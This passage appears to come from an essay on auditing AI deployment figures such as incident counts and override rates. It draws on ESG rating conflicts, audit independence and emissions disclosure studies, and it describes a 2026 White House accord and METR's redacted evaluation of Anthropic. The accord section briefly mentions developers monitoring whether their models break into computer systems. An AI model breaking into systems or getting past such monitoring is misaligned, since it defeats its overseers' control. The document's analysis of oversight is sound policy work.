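The firms that judge companies' figures also have conflicts of interest. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, studied the rating firm KLD, whose large shareholders they could identify because its parent company is publicly traded. KLD gave higher ratings to companies in which one of these shareholders also owned a large stake, especially when that shareholder held a bigger stake in KLD. Funds benefit from good ratings for the companies they own, because those ratings attract investors and fees.

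Raters that didn't share an owner with the companies didn't score them higher, and companies that started with high KLD ratings tended to do worse on ESG performance later. Both findings make it less likely that the companies were simply better. Tang and colleagues found little sign that the owners had pushed the companies to improve, and modest evidence that they had passed on information about how KLD rates. The study covers one rater in the early years of the market, and Tang and colleagues don't claim to have settled how the effect works.

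A rater's customers can influence its scores as much as its owners can. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, studied the takeovers of two ESG raters by the credit rating companies Moody's and S&P. Afterwards, the raters gave higher scores to companies that were already paying the new owner for other services. The effect was weaker for companies with more transparent ESG disclosure. This is a better argument for standardized figures than the hope that they will make raters agree.

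Raters can also change past scores. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared versions of Refinitiv's ratings downloaded at different times and found widespread changes to the scores for earlier years. Companies with higher scores had better share returns in the rewritten data, but not in the original data. An investor who tested the ratings on the rewritten data would have wrongly concluded that the scores available at the time could help pick shares.

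A rater may have good reasons to revise old scores, such as a better method, and companies will have to restate AI incident counts when they discover incidents late. The remedy is to keep every version with its date. If an insurer reported 12 incidents in August and raised the figure to 15 in March, both figures should stay published.

### What assurance covers

An outside auditor can check a company's figures at two levels. For *limited assurance*, the auditor mostly questions managers, reads through the calculations and looks for odd trends, then states that it found no reason to believe the figures are materially wrong. For *reasonable assurance*, the level of an ordinary financial audit, it also tests the company's internal controls and checks samples of the figures against original records, then gives its opinion that the figures are right in all material respects.

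The EU planned to move companies from limited to reasonable assurance but dropped the plan when it cut back its reporting rules. California's SB 253, as passed, starts with limited assurance for direct emissions and emissions from purchased energy, and requires reasonable assurance from 2030.

At either level, the auditor checks the figure against its definition but is not required to judge whether the definition is good. An insurer that counts a file as reviewed once staff open it could therefore get a clean opinion on a review rate of 100%, even if staff barely read any of the files.

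A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested how much this matters with an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual arrangement, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

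The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who pays. Auditors of large listed companies also have more to lose from a scandal than the small audit firms in Gujarat did. Still, a stock exchange or an insurance industry body could copy the arrangement for AI figures by collecting a levy and assigning the auditors itself, though companies are unlikely to volunteer for it.

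### What an auditor could check in AI figures

| Figure | Records an auditor could test | What the records don't show |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, hires and leavers | Payroll, tax filings, contractors' invoices | Why a post disappeared |
| Hours of tasks moved to AI | Usage logs, the original timing of the tasks | What staff would have done without AI |
| Override rate | Decision logs with times | Errors that reviewers approved |
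| Planted errors stopped | The list of planted errors, matched with the log | Whether real errors are as easy to spot |
| Incidents | Tickets, complaints, refunds, court claims | Harm that nobody noticed |

Payroll is the easiest figure to check, because accountants already audit it. A statement of cause, like the checkbox on New York's layoff notices for whether automation played a part, is nearly impossible to confirm, but an auditor could compare it with other documents. If the board approved 40 layoffs based on a paper about savings from AI, and the company told the state that automation played no part, the auditor would have found a contradiction without having to decide what caused the layoffs.

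Checking entries in an incident log can show whether they are accurate, but not whether other incidents are missing. An auditor who draws 60 tickets from the log and finds them all correctly described can be fairly confident that no more than about 5% of the log is wrong. To find missing incidents, the auditor has to start from other records, such as 100 refunds that turn out to have followed AI errors. If only 60 of those refunds appear in the log, the company is missing a good part of its incidents. This check would still miss harm to customers who never complained.

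Logs are useful as evidence only if the people whose performance they record can't edit them. A standard should therefore set rules for how long companies keep logs and who can change them. These rules may make the reported figures more reliable than adding more metrics would.

### The first outside checks of AI developers

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees all of it.

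In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

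The accord also doesn't specify who may do the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't set out an auditor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could agree a narrow scope with a firm that had helped design the controls, and customers might take a favourable result as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules would probably bring it business, but the criticism fits what happened in Gujarat.

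In one outside check that has already produced results, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

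In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. METR discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't retrace most of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

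METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get a report at all. A British parliamentary committee asked for more, but in a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full version and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

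Financial auditors don't normally publish their working papers. Readers rely instead on the fact that auditors need a licence, that clients and investors can sue them, and that regulators can inspect the papers. AI evaluators don't have a comparable system yet, so readers of METR's report have to rely mostly on METR's reputation.

The access revealed something outsiders couldn't have found. In August, Anthropic's public risk report had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but "about two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk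 Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, an earlier METR review (2026) had found that the evidence in Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the report's conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse.

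None of this work covers deployment metrics. The accord's auditors will look at developers' safety controls, and METR looked at the speed of research. A bank that uses the same companies' models still has nobody checking how many jobs it gave to AI, how many errors its reviewers catch or how many customers its AI harmed. A bank's auditor could have the same right as METR to say publicly what the client withheld.

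### Whether a gameable figure can still do good

A metric can be worth publishing even if companies game it. Studies of mandatory emissions reporting suggest that when companies respond partly by cheating and partly by improving, the improvement can still be worth having.

The United Kingdom has required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that the companies' emissions then fell by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, with no significant change in their gross margins. The researchers used emissions data from the EU's carbon market, where outside verifiers check each plant, so companies couldn't have produced the fall just by writing a flattering report.

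*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that emissions fell 7.9% at US sites covered by the EPA's programme. The drop came after the sites could see one another's figures, which suggests that managers compared themselves with their competitors. Yang and colleagues found companies in the same programme shifting emissions to exempt plants, so the 7.9% drop at reporting sites may overstate the overall reduction.

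These results are encouraging, but they cover only direct emissions from individual sites, which engineers calculate from fuel use or read off instruments. This is the part of carbon accounting where companies have the least discretion. The results provide little evidence about scope 3, where the technology companies' omissions were. For AI, the nearest equivalent to direct site emissions is a headcount by site and occupation. Even that comparison is loose, because everyone agrees that lower emissions are better, while an insurer's shareholders want fewer claims handlers and its staff want more.

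Whether pressure to improve a reported figure helps depends largely on the easiest way to improve it. Maple, the insurer that noticed only 20 of its 100 incidents, could most easily halve its published count by checking less. Pressure on the count alone would therefore tend to make Maple's customers worse off, since an insurer doesn't compensate people for errors it hasn't found.

Publishing who found each incident makes it harder to hide a cut in checking. If Maple's staff found 15 of the 20 incidents and customers found the other five, checking less so that staff found only five would reduce the total to ten. But the share found by customers would double from 25% to 50%, and an auditor could confirm that share from the complaints file.
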